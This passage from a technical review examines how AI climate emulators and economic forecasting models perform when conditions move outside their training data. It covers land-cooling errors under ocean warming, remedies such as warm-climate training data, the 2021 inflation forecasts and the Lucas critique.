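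The three models that simulated cooling over land were the same three that understated recent warming, so the historical trend was some sign of the problem. Average errors over the training period were a much weaker sign. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) reports average temperature errors for 1979 to 2014 of 0.07 °C for NeuralGCM and 0.09 °C for both ACE2.1-ERA5 and cBottle. Those errors would have given a user almost no reason to prefer NeuralGCM to the other two.

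The cause of the cooling is unclear. Sea temperature has no value over land, so each group had to decide what to give its network there. Some used a constant and left it unchanged in the warmed runs. DLESyM's designers interpolated from the surrounding sea and warmed those values too, which may have helped the model warm the land. But ACE2.1-ERA5 and NeuralGCM both merged sea temperatures with separate land values and got opposite results, so the treatment of land cannot be the whole explanation. DLESyM has no physical core, so its success shows that a plausible response does not require one.

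Nobody has observed an ocean that is 4 °C warmer everywhere, so GFDL-CM4 is only a reference. It had results only for the 4 °C case. Theory and observations make cooling over land implausible, but they do not determine exactly how much the land should warm, so closeness to GFDL-CM4's amount of warming measures only agreement with one physical model. The experiment is also artificial, because real warming varies from place to place and comes with more carbon dioxide.

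#### Agreement between models

Modellers often treat agreement between several models as a sign of reliability. Landsberg and colleagues measured this agreement for five of the AI models, leaving out cBottle, MD-1.5 and the coarser NeuralGCM. For the historical period, the AI models' average temperatures had a variance of 0.73 °C², compared with 2.18 °C² for five physical models. With the sea 2 °C warmer, the AI models' variance rose to 1.42 °C², with a wide uncertainty range of 0.78 to 1.70 °C².

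The researchers think the AI models agree about the past partly because they all learned the seasonal cycle from the same dataset. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they will be right in a warmer climate. The AI models also produced milder extremes than the physical models, in which the hottest 1% of months over land were more than 1 °C hotter. However, the AI models' variability was closer to ERA5's. It was somewhat too low, while the physical models' variability was too high.

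### Substitutes for the future

Researchers cannot check a projection against the future climate, so they look for other changes that resemble it. One candidate is the seasonal cycle, in which a region's air goes from cold and dry to warm and moist. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues used this cycle to test how errors grow as conditions move away from the training data.

They measured the size of a shift by its *energy distance*. Let X and X′ be independent random draws from one set of conditions, and Y and Y′ independent draws from another. The energy distance is

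2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where E means the average and |·| the distance between two draws. It compares the typical gap between the two sets with the typical gaps within each. Suppose winter days are 10 °C or 12 °C with equal chances, and summer days are 14 °C or 16 °C. A winter day and a summer day differ by 4 °C on average, and two days from the same season differ by 1 °C, so the distance is 8 − 1 − 1 = 6. If summer days were 11 °C or 13 °C, it would be 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. It is zero only when the distributions are identical.

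The researchers first checked whether a change of season is a reasonable substitute for a change of climate. They trained up to 200 small networks to predict monthly rainfall from temperature, moisture and air pressure patterns. They trained one version of each network on the cooler season and tested it on the warmer one. They trained another on data from 1979 to 1988 and tested it on data from 2019 to 2025. In three of four regions, the designs that performed better across the change of season also tended to perform better across the change of climate. The relationship was unreliable where the change in climate was small compared with the change between seasons.

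In their main test, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues used seven designs of emulator, the kind of network that represents small-scale processes such as clouds and convection in a hybrid model. They trained each design separately on each of four seasons in each of four regions, with three random starting points, which produced 336 trained models. They then tested each model on the other three seasons, for a total of 1,008 results.

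Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so the researchers divided each model's error by the error of a model trained on the test season. If a winter-trained model has an error of 3 in summer and a summer-trained model has an error of 2, the ratio is 1.5. The ratio generally rose with the energy distance, and this held across regions, seasons, designs and groups of predicted variables. Some variables were exceptions. Using one number to describe a shift has a weakness, because a large overall shift may involve few of the inputs that matter for a particular variable.

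The seasonal test is easy to run because the data already exist. But the concentration of carbon dioxide is almost the same in January and July, so the test shows little about how an emulator responds to changes in carbon dioxide. A model that fails when the seasons change is unlikely to be reliable in a new climate, but passing the test doesn't rule out failure there.

#### Future emissions without future data

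In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested emulators that predict climate from emissions on "no-analog" climates, which fall outside the range of the historical training data. They trained three neural networks on simulations of 1850 to 2014 and tested them on simulations of the rest of the 21st century under low and high emissions. One network was ClimaX, a foundation model that other researchers had already pretrained on many climate simulations.

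Under high emissions, rainfall errors were 3.5 to 8.4% higher than for unseen months from the historical period. Temperature errors fell slightly for the two simpler networks but rose by 6 to 8% for ClimaX, which remained the most accurate of the three.

These small increases in error are not good evidence that the networks can extrapolate, because the networks were inaccurate to begin with. Their errors were between 0.8 and 1.1, while leading emulators reach 0.2 to 0.3 on the same kind of measure, and a network that has learned little about the past has little accuracy to lose. ClimaX may also have had an easier test, because its pretraining included historical runs of the kind of physical model that supplied the test data. The study provides weaker support for any ranking of designs than for the claim that rainfall is harder to project than temperature.

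#### The climate of 6,000 years ago

Past climates are another possible substitute. In the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, a slightly different orbit changed how much sunlight the Earth received in each season. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained an ocean emulator on about 290 years of a simulated pre-industrial climate. They then gave the emulator the winds, surface heating and sunlight from a mid-Holocene simulation by the same physical model.

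This test involves a new combination of familiar values. At most 0.01% of the mid-Holocene temperatures and salinities in any region were outside the pre-industrial range, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation with about twice the carbon dioxide.

The emulator reproduced much of the pattern of change in the seasonal cycle in the upper 500 metres of the Pacific. Its correlation with the physical model was 0.87, but the change was too weak, at 66% of the correct amplitude. An emulator trained on the mid-Holocene and tested in both climates reached 72%. Each emulator reproduced the seasonal cycle of its own training climate almost exactly, so the weakness appeared only when it was applied to a different climate. Neither emulator reproduced the slow changes deep in the ocean, which strongly affect how much heat the ocean takes up over a century.

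The pre-industrial emulator's response to the new conditions got worse late in training, so Subel and Zanna used an earlier version. Their result fits Falasca's argument, because a smaller error on the training climate did not ensure a better forced response. It also suggests that an emulator can understate change even when conditions stay within the old range but combine in new ways.

### Remedies, starting with the best supported

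#### Training on simulated warm climates

The strongest evidence supports adding simulations of warmer climates to the training data, provided that the causes of warming vary separately. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, started from two earlier versions of ACE2 that had carbon dioxide as an input and had been trained on simulations by SHiELD, a physical model of the atmosphere.

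One version was trained on simulations of the historical period. When the researchers warmed the sea without adding carbon dioxide, it predicted that the land would cool. The other was trained on three stable climates, with one, two and four times the recent level of carbon dioxide. It reproduced an unseen climate with three times the recent level, which was within its training range. But when the researchers abruptly quadrupled the carbon dioxide, its atmosphere reached the final warm state within about 90 days, although the ocean had barely begun to warm and the extra heat in the simulated air had no physical source.

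A model can fit its training data and still predict that land will cool when the ocean warms. Suppose that in all the training data, each degree of ocean warming came with 100 parts per million more carbon dioxide and 1.5 degrees of warming over land. One rule that fits is 1.5 degrees of land warming per degree of ocean warming. Another is 2 degrees of land warming per 100 parts per million of added carbon dioxide, minus 0.5 degrees per degree of ocean warming. If the ocean then warms by 4 degrees and carbon dioxide stays fixed, the first rule predicts 6 degrees of warming over land and the second predicts 2 degrees of cooling. This cannot explain the cooling in AIMIP, because the models there had no carbon dioxide input. However, uniform ocean warming was also a combination absent from their training data.

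Clark and colleagues ran nine new five-year SHiELD simulations that varied carbon dioxide independently of sea temperature. The sea warmed by 1 °C a year, while the carbon dioxide concentration jumped every 30 days to a random level between a quarter of a central value and four times that value. They trained a new emulator on a mixture of these runs and some of the older ones, with a rule that conserves energy globally. It accurately reproduced SHiELD's response both to a 4 °C warmer sea and to an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide, neither of which was in its training data. It also did about as well as the two earlier versions on the tasks they had handled well, with about a quarter less training data than either.

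The warm examples used in this remedy all came from SHiELD, a physics-based model that calculates how carbon dioxide affects radiation and how air moves. The new training runs turned much of the emulator's task into interpolation, because SHiELD had done the extrapolating. SHiELD's errors also carry over to the emulator. Beucler and colleagues stress in their review that tests against held-out simulations show how closely an emulator matches its reference model, not the Earth. Physical models still give different estimates of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. An emulator can run a physical model's projection thousands of times, which helps to estimate the range of natural variation, but these runs add no independent evidence that the projection is right.

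#### Inputs that change little with the climate

A different remedy requires no training data from the new climate. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) applies it to neural networks that represent small-scale processes inside climate models. Earlier networks worked acceptably at 1 to 2 °C of warming but made large errors at 4 °C, and forcing them to obey conservation laws did not fix this.

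One cause is that warm air can hold much more water vapour. At sea level, air at 80% relative humidity contains about 12 grams of vapour per kilogram at 20 °C and about 19 grams at 28 °C. If a network's input is the amount of vapour, a warmer climate gives it values that never occurred in its training data. If the input is relative humidity instead, the value is 80% in both cases. The researchers also replaced temperature with a measure of how strongly a parcel of air would rise, which is closer to what drives storms. They made a similar change to the input for heat carried by evaporation.

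Researchers trained networks on simulations with a cold surface and tested them on simulations up to 8 °C warmer. When the inputs included relative humidity instead of the amount of vapour, the networks stayed accurate across climates in three different atmospheric models. This uses an invariance, since the relation between relative humidity and cloud formation changes much less with warming than the relation between vapour and cloud formation.

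The evidence is narrower than it is for simulated warm climates. The researchers tested the networks' individual predictions, but not decades-long simulations in which errors could build up. They also used simulations of a warmer climate to rank the possible inputs, though simulations of an even warmer climate confirmed the ranking. Someone with only historical data would have to use theory to choose the inputs.

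#### Dividing the problem along physical lines

To predict how much sunlight and heat radiation reaches the ground, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tried splitting the problem into physically meaningful parts. A simple physical model with separate formulas for clear and cloudy skies, and only 38 adjustable numbers, held up best when the season changed but was the least accurate in the season it was fitted to. They then trained separate neural networks for clear and cloudy skies and gave each only the relevant inputs. The combination held up better than the other networks and was more accurate on familiar data than the physical model. So far this has worked for two quantities under a change of season, and the designers had to know how to divide the problem.

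#### Keeping a physical core

The case for hybrid models is based more on theory than on direct tests. NeuralGCM did well in AIMIP's warmed runs, but so did DLESyM, and nobody compared NeuralGCM with the same model without its physical core.

Hybrid models let designers choose which parts to learn from data. The Climate Modeling Alliance's hybrid model, CliMA, uses equations to describe how greenhouse gases affect radiation, because researchers cannot separate the gases' direct effect from that of rising temperatures using the historical record. The model learns its treatment of snow from observations. Beucler and colleagues argue in their review that this is reasonable because today's snow conditions, across elevations and latitudes, probably already include those of a warmer world.

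## Economic forecasts across a change of regime

Economists have nothing as secure as the physical laws that climate modellers can build on, which will still hold in a warmer world. The relations between prices, jobs and interest rates depend on institutions, habits and expectations, and can change when policy changes, a problem known as the Lucas critique. But economies have gone through many structural breaks, so researchers can check how forecasts performed across them.

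### Why a shift in the mean does so much damage

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have studied failed forecasts since the 1990s. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) summarises one of their main results, that when forecasts fail after a structural break, the cause is usually a shift in the fixed parts of the process, such as the constant that sets a series' long-run mean.

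Suppose inflation each year equals 1 plus half of last year's inflation, plus some noise. The long-run mean m satisfies m = 1 + 0.5m, so it is 2%. One year the constant jumps from 1 to 3, which raises the mean to 6%, but a forecaster keeps using the old equation. Without the noise, the next four years look like this.

| Year after the jump | Actual inflation | Old model's forecast | Error | Forecast with intercept correction | Error |
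|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 2 | 2% | 2 |
| 2 | 5% | 3% | 2 | 5% | 0 |
| 3 | 5.5% | 3.5% | 2 | 5.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 5.75% | 3.75% | 2 | 5.75% | 0 |

The old model's forecasts are 2 points too low every year, even though each one uses the previous year's actual inflation. A forecast for all four years made before the jump is even less accurate, because it stays at 2% and misses by 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 points.

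A change in the slope harms forecasts less if the mean stays the same. If the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the constant falls from 1 to 0.4, for example, the mean stays at 2% and the old model's error is 0.3 × (last year's inflation − 2). The error is positive after years with inflation above 2% and negative after years below it, so the errors tend to cancel.

An *intercept correction* adds the old model's latest error to its next forecast. In the table, it removes the whole error from the second year on, even though the forecaster has not re-estimated the model and may not know why it failed. The correction also adds noise. If nothing has changed and last year's error was pure chance, the correction adds that error to this year's chance error and doubles the variance. It doesn't help in the first year because it needs at least one error from the new regime.

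### Forecasting the pandemic

In 2020, many economic series moved further in a month than they ever had. Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, used these movements to compare models that can predict values outside their training range with models that can't. They forecast twelve British indicators one to three months ahead, using 112 monthly UK series and 19 American ones.

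Like the regression tree in the falling-ball example, random forests and boosted trees (sequences of trees in which each corrects the ones before) cannot predict values outside the range of outcomes in their training data. A *macroeconomic random forest* can, because it fits a small linear regression in each group of similar months instead of taking the group's average. The table shows the best learner for forecasting four of the targets one month ahead. The score is the learner's mean squared error divided by that of a simple autoregression, which uses only the series' own past, so a score of 0.7 means a 30% smaller mean squared error.

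| Target | Best learner | Can it leave its range? | Score | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | Macroeconomic random forest with broad economic factors | Yes | 0.69 | 2011–2020 |
| Employment | Macroeconomic random forest with broad economic factors | Yes | 0.95 | 2011–2020 |
| Housing part of the retail price index | Macroeconomic random forest with the series' own past in its linear part | Yes | 0.54 | 2020 |
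| Manufacturers' prices | Random forest with averaged inputs | No | 0.55 | 2020 |

The first two scores cover a longer period because the paper's table for the pandemic months repeats the numbers for 2011–2020. This matters little for hours worked, because the advantage of the four macroeconomic random forests must have come from 2020. They scored 0.69 to 0.78 over the whole period but 1.03 to 1.06 for 2011–2019. All the other machine-learning methods did worse than the autoregression. The successful models reacted faster once hours had begun to fall, rather than foreseeing the fall. Their squared errors for forecasts three months ahead were 1.4 to 4.7 times the autoregression's.

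Employment barely fell because the government stepped in to protect jobs, so models that extrapolated too much did badly. The linear model that had been best before the pandemic predicted a collapse that did not happen, and in 2020 no linear model using other data beat a forecast of no change. The best model for employment two and three months ahead was an ordinary random forest with averaged inputs. It could not predict values outside the range of its training data, but this did no harm because employment stayed within that range.

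Models that can extrapolate may still forecast badly, as happened with house prices. Macroeconomic random forests that used only past house prices in their linear part had scores of 0.54 and 0.75 one month ahead. Two versions that added broad economic factors to the linear part did far worse, scoring 45 and 106. The training data began in 1998 and contained only one recession, in 2008–09, when house prices fell along with everything else. Most of the models with many inputs therefore predicted another housing crash. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that an economist would have known this link was peculiar to 2008, but that the models could not have learned this from the training data.

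The paper concludes that nonlinear methods able to extrapolate had an advantage. Its results cover less than a year of very unusual data and support a narrower conclusion. These methods had an advantage for hours worked, where the outcome left its old range, but for the other targets it mattered more which past relationship a model applied to 2020.

#### After the pandemic

Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *LGB+*, used a range of methods to forecast six quarterly American series through early 2025. His own method, LGB+, is a form of boosted trees that can also add linear terms. He found that most models that did well before the pandemic did poorly after it, and vice versa. The table gives some of the root-mean-square errors relative to an autoregression.

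| Forecast | 2007–2019 | After the pandemic, to early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LGB+, unemployment one quarter ahead | 0.67 | 1.39 |
| Kernel model, unemployment one quarter ahead | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Kernel model, inflation two quarters ahead | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Professional forecasters, unemployment four quarters ahead | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Professional forecasters, inflation one quarter ahead | 0.86 | 1.59 |

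The kernel model became the best machine-learning method for forecasting inflation but got even worse at forecasting unemployment, so choosing a model by its overall record would not have worked. The exact ratios mean less than the change in ranking, because the second period has only 13 to 17 quarters, depending on the series, and the autoregression also did badly in parts of it.

Some of the models' best inputs later made their forecasts worse. Building permits were the most useful predictor of new housing before the pandemic, but afterwards the forecasts would have been better without them. After the interest-rate rises of 2022, falling output of industrial materials signalled a recession, as it had in the past, but no recession came. Goulet Coulombe reports that only the professional forecasters avoided predicting one. He credits their judgement and up-to-date information, which seems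 a plausible explanation for their forecasts of unemployment and industrial production. But their error for GDP one quarter ahead went from 10% below the autoregression's to 20% above it.

*Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) tested six *time-series foundation models* on 120 American economic series. These models are large networks pretrained on many kinds of numerical data. Up to 2019, only three of the six could compete with a simple autoregression, and those three did about as well as standard econometric models or slightly worse. They did relatively better in 2020–2022, but their training data included the pandemic, so this is not evidence that they could have forecast it.

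### The American inflation of 2021

In 2021, American consumer prices rose at an average annualised rate of 6.93%. Stevanović compares this with average forecasts made during the year: 3.89% from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, 3.37% from Blue Chip (a monthly survey of business economists) and 2.65% from the Congressional Budget Office.

The comparison somewhat overstates the error. In December, with most of the year's data published, the Blue Chip forecasters still predicted 4.6% and hardly disagreed with each other. They were probably forecasting a different measure, the rise in the average price level from 2020 to 2021, which was 4.7%. Stevanović himself warns that the definitions vary. But Blue Chip's January forecast of 2.0% was far too low on any measure.

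#### The case that the sample was to blame

Stevanović argues that the composition of the data mattered more than the form of the model. Most of the record since 1960 comes from calm years, especially the long period of low and stable inflation that began in the mid-1980s. If inflation averages 2% in 90% of a sample and 6% in the other 10%, a model that weights every month equally will forecast about 2.4%, which is 3.6 points too low whenever the high-inflation regime returns.

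To test this, he forecast each month of 2021 from December 2020, without updating. His basic model predicts inflation from the previous month's inflation and forecast error. He then compared more elaborate models on the full sample with the basic model adjusted towards the 1970s.

| Method | Average forecast for 2021 |
|---|---|
| Basic model, data from 1960 to 2020 | 3.52% |
| Model that switches between a low- and a high-inflation regime | 3.29% |
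| Average of five machine-learning models with about 128 series | 3.00% |
| Model whose coefficients drift over time | 1.73% |
| Basic model plus its errors from 1978–79 | 6.83% |
| Basic model plus its average errors from 1973–1980 | 5.00% |
| Basic model re-estimated on 1973–1980 | 6.19% |
| Basic model with more weight on months when oil prices moved as in December 2020 | 7.82% |
| Outcome | 6.93% |

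The elaborate models did no better than the basic one. The switching model gives the high-inflation regime much probability only after high inflation appears in its data, and by December 2020 none had appeared. The drifting model did worst because it had adapted to the falling prices of early 2020.

The 6.83% comes from a modified intercept correction. An ordinary correction uses the latest error, but in December 2020 there was not yet an error from the new regime. Stevanović therefore used errors from an older episode. He fitted the model to data up to January 1978, recorded its error in each of the next twelve months, and added those errors to the twelve forecasts for 2021.

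The corrected forecast is less impressive month by month. It was 4.75% for June, when the outcome was 10.11%, and 8.28% for August, when the outcome was 3.41%. Over the year its average monthly miss was 2.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the basic model. Most of the improvement is in the annual average, where misses in opposite directions cancel. Stevanović defends the annual average as the figure that mattered to policy, which is reasonable, but it tests the method against only one outcome.

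For each of eight other price indices, one of the adjusted forecasts came closer to the outcome than any of the unadjusted ones, but the best adjustment varied by index. For consumer prices excluding food and energy, the version weighted by oil prices predicted 2.21%, almost the same as the basic model's 2.18%, while the outcome was 5.34%.

#### People who remembered the 1970s

If the sample was the problem, people with longer memories should have done better. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in February 2021, the median forecast for inflation over the next year was 4.0% among respondents over 60 and 3.0% among those under 40. By mid-year, the older group's median was near 6% and the younger group's was still below 5%. The gap peaked at almost 2 percentage points, compared with about half a point before 2020.

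The steep rise in the gap fits the idea that people learn from the inflation they have lived through. But older people had expected higher inflation than younger people for years, and a group that usually expects higher inflation will seem to have predicted any surge in prices. The survey comparison also doesn't control for other differences between the age groups, such as what they buy.

Stevanović therefore tried the idea on language models, where he could hold everything else fixed. He gave versions of Claude and ChatGPT the economic data available in January, April, July and October 2021 and asked for monthly forecasts. Some prompts described an economist who had worked through the oil embargo and high inflation of the 1970s, some described one whose career began in the mid-2000s, and some gave no history. He ran each prompt five times on each model for each of the four dates, for 120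 forecasts in all.

With the January data, the "experienced" persona predicted an average of 3.87% for 2021 and the "young" one 2.42%. With the April data, the figures were 5.33% and 3.63%. The forecasts without a persona fell in between.

Both models had learned from text written after 2021, so they may have already known the outcomes they were asked to forecast. Stevanović therefore looks only at the gap between the personas' forecasts, which stays the same if such knowledge raises both by 1 point. But if the words "oil embargo" call up later articles that compare 2021 with the 1970s, and this adds 2 points to the experienced persona's forecast and 1 to the young one's, the gap will be 1 point too wide. Stevanović raises this objection himself and replies that the gap shrank to 0.38 points in October, as expected if the personas were learning from new data.

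The study's own numbers contradict that reply. The October figures are averages for the whole year, and the prompt already included inflation up to September, so the gap looks narrower only because nine of the twelve months were the same for both personas. For the remaining three months, the experienced persona predicted 5.9, 5.5 and 5.2%, and the young one 4.6, 3.9 and 3.5%. The average gap is about 1.5 points, as wide as in January. The experiment shows that describing a past to a language model can change its forecast by a point or more. It gives little reason to think the change makes the forecast better, since the persona that did well is the one whose history happened to match 2021.

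### Could anyone have chosen the 1970s in advance?

The adjusted forecasts depend on picking the right episode. Stevanović says a forecaster could have made that choice in December 2020, because supply chains were under severe strain, oil prices were recovering quickly, and monetary and fiscal policy were very loose. However, he measures supply-chain strain with an index that the New York Fed first published in January 2022, though some of the shipping costs and business surveys behind it were available at the time. He also reports that he made such a forecast in May 2021, and that living through hyperinflation in Yugoslavia may have prompted it. The idea was therefore available early, but annualised monthly inflation had already passed 6% by then, and one correct forecast can't show how often such hunches succeed.

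Stevanović considers another candidate, the inflation of the Korean War, but rejects it because it was brief and came mainly from a surge in demand. Yet he also cites research by Giannone and Primiceri that found that demand was also the main driver of inflation after the pandemic, which weakens the second reason. In July 2021, economists at the White House Council of Economic Advisers compared six earlier inflationary episodes and judged the years just after the Second World War a closer parallel than the 1970s. They expected inflation to fall quickly once supply recovered. Inflation kept rising for another year, to about 9% in June 2022, and then fell to about 3% within twelve months. The post-war years were arguably the better guide to how the inflation would end, although the 1970s were the better guide to how high it was in 2021.

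A forecaster could also have chosen a period when loose money did not lead to high inflation, such as 2010–2012, the young persona's reference point. A fair test would apply the method every time conditions looked threatening and count the false alarms. Testing it on 2021 alone can't reveal any, because inflation did rise that year.

Even within the 1970s, the choice of months heavily affects the forecast. The intercept correction gives 6 to 8% inflation for 2021 when it uses errors from starting dates between September 1977 and April 1979, but negative inflation with starting dates in 1974 and 1975, because inflation had slowed after the first oil shock. Stevanović explains that he chose 1978 because it resembled early 2021, but early 2021 comes after the forecast date. Re-estimating the model on part of the 1970s gives steadier results, with 34 of the 56 periods he tried producing forecasts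 between 5.5 and 8.5%. But the same model and period, 1973–1980, gave 6.19% in one software package and 7.69% in another, which suggests that eight years of data aren't enough to estimate the model precisely.

Stevanović's best evidence that the method doesn't depend on hindsight is a second test, in which he forecast 1979 from December 1978 with the first oil shock as the analogue. The outcome was 12.45%. The basic model predicted 8.00%, the re-estimated one 9.08% and the intercept correction 12.92%. The version weighted by oil prices, the only one in which the forecaster doesn't choose the analogue, predicted 7.71%, which was less accurate than the basic model. Oil prices were not yet rising fast at the end of 1978, so this version gave little weight to the months of the first oil shock.

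Some models do pick sensible precedents. Goulet Coulombe rewrites a forecast as a weighted sum of past outcomes, which reveals the quarters it draws on. When forecasting new housing in September 2022, after mortgage rates had roughly doubled, the model relied on the previous few quarters and on 1981, another time of very high rates. It gave almost no weight to the crash of 2007–08, which had come from bad loans. This model avoided the mistake that the British models of 2020 made. Its training data began in 1961 and included several recessions with different causes, while theirs included only one recession.

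The claim about the sample is therefore partly right. Given that 2021 would resemble the 1970s, the choice of data mattered much more than the choice of model. But a forecaster in December 2020 did not know this, and should have assigned it a probability. With a 30% chance of a repeat, the weighted average of the two forecasts is 0.3 × 6.83 + 0.7 × 3.52, or about 4.5%. This is better than the consensus forecast, but still well below the outcome.

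Part of the inflation also came from decisions that nobody had made by December 2020. Congress passed a large stimulus package in March 2021, and Giannone and Primiceri estimate that the Federal Reserve's loose policy added about 3 percentage points to inflation at its peak. Reweighting old data could not have accounted for those choices, so the near-perfect forecast of 6.83% must be partly luck.

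### When there is no analogue

Borrowing forecast errors from the past works only if there was a similar episode to borrow from. Stevanović assumes that familiar forces drove the inflation of 2021 with unusual strength, and cites work by Stock and Watson in support. If the forces are new, no past episode offers suitable errors, and using one anyway can make the forecast worse, as using 2008 did for British house prices.

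The remaining option is to react quickly once the new regime produces data. When Stevanović let the drifting model update every month and forecast only one month ahead, its average forecast for 2021 rose from 1.73% to 4.88%. This was a large improvement, but the forecast was still 2 percentage points too low. Faster updating is most useful for decisions that someone can revise every month. It helps much less with setting interest rates, because they can take a year or more to have their full effect on prices.

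## When policy and prediction change what is being predicted

People change their behaviour when they hear a forecast or learn of a new policy, whereas a hurricane follows the same course whether or not anyone forecasts it. The inflation forecasts of 2021 missed mainly because outside conditions changed. But a decision informed by a model can also cause a structural break that makes the model fail.

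### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that estimates made under an old policy cannot show what a new one will do. An econometric model summarises the decisions of households and firms, such as how much to save or produce. The best decision depends on how prices, incomes and taxes are likely to behave, and policy affects that behaviour. A change of policy therefore changes people's decisions, and with them the relations in the model.

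One of his examples was the Phillips curve, a historical pattern in which unemployment is low when inflation is high. The major forecasting models of the time implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Lucas described how the pattern could be real and still mislead a government that relied on it. In his model, producers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. A higher price may mean that demand for the product has risen, which makes extra production worthwhile, or only that all prices have risen. Producers can't tell which, so they respond partially, and total output follows the rule

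output gap = b × (inflation − expected inflation),

where the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its trend.

Suppose b = 0.5, and for decades inflation has varied unpredictably between 0 and 4% around an average of 2%, so everyone expects 2%. An economist who has data only on inflation and output will find that the output gap equals 0.5 × inflation − 1. This line fits every year perfectly, and it implies that steady inflation of 4% would keep output 1% above trend permanently.

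| Situation | Inflation | Expected inflation | Gap predicted by the old line | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unusual year under the old policy | 4% | 2% | +1% | +1% |
| Lasting inflation of 4%, once people expect it | 4% | 4% | +1% | 0 |
| Sudden return to the old policy | 2% | 4% | 0 | −1% |

If the government announces the new policy and people believe it, output does not rise. If the government doesn't announce it, output rises at first, but the gain fades as people recognize the policy. A check for unfamiliar inputs would not have flagged the 4% inflation, because the historical data include years at that rate and only its persistence was new.

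The slope b can change too. In Lucas's model it equals k × τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices, σ² is the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level, and k measures how willing producers are to shift production over time. If σ² equals τ², the slope is k/2. If erratic policy then triples σ², the slope falls to k/4, because producers learn that a higher price usually reflects only inflation.

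These errors can be large and can go in either direction. Lucas re-examined estimates of how much a tax credit for buying equipment raises investment. The estimates assumed that firms regarded each credit as permanent, but firms that expect a credit to end have a reason to invest before it does. He calculated that a credit typically absent for five years and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the estimated effect. The figure is rough because it assumes that firms adjust fully within a year.

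Forecasters already kept their short-term forecasts accurate by correcting the models' intercepts after a run of errors. Lucas did not dispute that accuracy, but he argued that it is no evidence about what would happen under a different policy. He was more hopeful about predicting the effects of rules that a government announces and people understand, because economists can then work out what people will expect.

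### When a policy change is small enough

Central banks adjust their policies routinely, and economists could hardly advise them if every adjustment made the old estimates useless. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, argue that many adjustments leave those estimates usable. They separate an action's direct effect, which occurs even if people think the policy regime is unchanged, from the effect of any change in that belief. A linear model fitted to one regime captures only the direct effect.

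In Leeper and Zha's simulated economy, the money supply grows by an average of about 3% a year in one regime and 13% in the other. The public cannot observe the regime and infers it from money growth. Leeper and Zha compared two monetary expansions of the same total size. One added two-thirds of a typical monthly shock in each of 48 months, and the other added eight times a typical monthly shock in each of the first four months.

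After four years, the small, lasting expansion had directly raised output by 3.45 standard deviations of its usual response to policy, but the change in beliefs had lowered it by 3.50, cancelling the gain. The large, brief expansion quickly convinced the public that the regime had changed, but beliefs soon reverted, and after four years they had lowered output by only 0.17. A small change that persists can therefore distort a model's predictions more than a large one that ends quickly.

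Leeper and Zha call an intervention "modest" if its direct effect is well below two standard deviations. They find that many actions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest by this test, but the test can raise false alarms. When the two regimes were closer together, with money growth of 6.4% and 9.4%, the lasting expansion had a direct effect of 3.32, but the change in beliefs took away only 0.06. The test can also miss a problem if the public already doubts that the current regime will last.

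Economists still accept a version of this defence. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) describes the approach as sensible for modest interventions over short horizons. It also shows how easily an analysis can exceed that limit. Its calculation of the best path for American interest rates in 2006–2007 required large policy surprises for several quarters in a row, which the public would be unlikely to keep treating as surprises.

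A newer approach by McKay and Wolf and by Barnichon and Mesters uses the economy's past responses to news about future policy. Economists combine these responses to work out the effect of a new rule, including its effect on expectations. This avoids the Lucas critique in a large class of linear models, but it requires data on several distinct kinds of policy news. Both approaches work best for policies that resemble past ones, so they help less with a policy that has no precedent.

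### Models built from theory

For a larger change, economists need relations that policy does not alter. Many central banks look for them with *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) models. These models specify what households and firms want, what they can produce, and which rule the government follows. Households and firms plan ahead, random shocks hit the economy, and supply must match demand in every market. To study a new policy rule, economists solve the model again, and the plans of households and firms change. The parameters for preferences and technology stay the same, so economists call them "deep" or "structural".

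Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, tested whether structural parameters stay fixed by fitting a DSGE model to 184 quarters of American data and allowing its parameters to drift. The Federal Reserve's response to inflation strengthened after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, which was a change of policy. But the parameters for price and wage rigidity also moved, and rigidity was lower when inflation was higher. A model that treats rigidity as fixed could therefore be wrong about the effects of a move to much higher inflation.

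The estimates are imprecise, and Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez held the size of the economic shocks constant, so changes in volatility may have looked like drift. Drift can also result from a wrong model. They give the example of an economy with young and old generations, which an economist models as a single household that lives forever. As the age mix of the population changes, the household seems to become more or less patient. The model's estimate of patience therefore can't be relied on in a new regime, even though people's true preferences haven't changed.

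#### Training data generated from theory

A DSGE model can simulate states and policies that appear in no historical record. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) uses such simulations to train and test machine-learning models. Its benchmark, DSGE-Gym, gives a machine-learning model the current state of a simulated economy and the upcoming shocks, and it must predict the next quarter. The benchmark measures errors in units of each variable's ordinary standard deviation.

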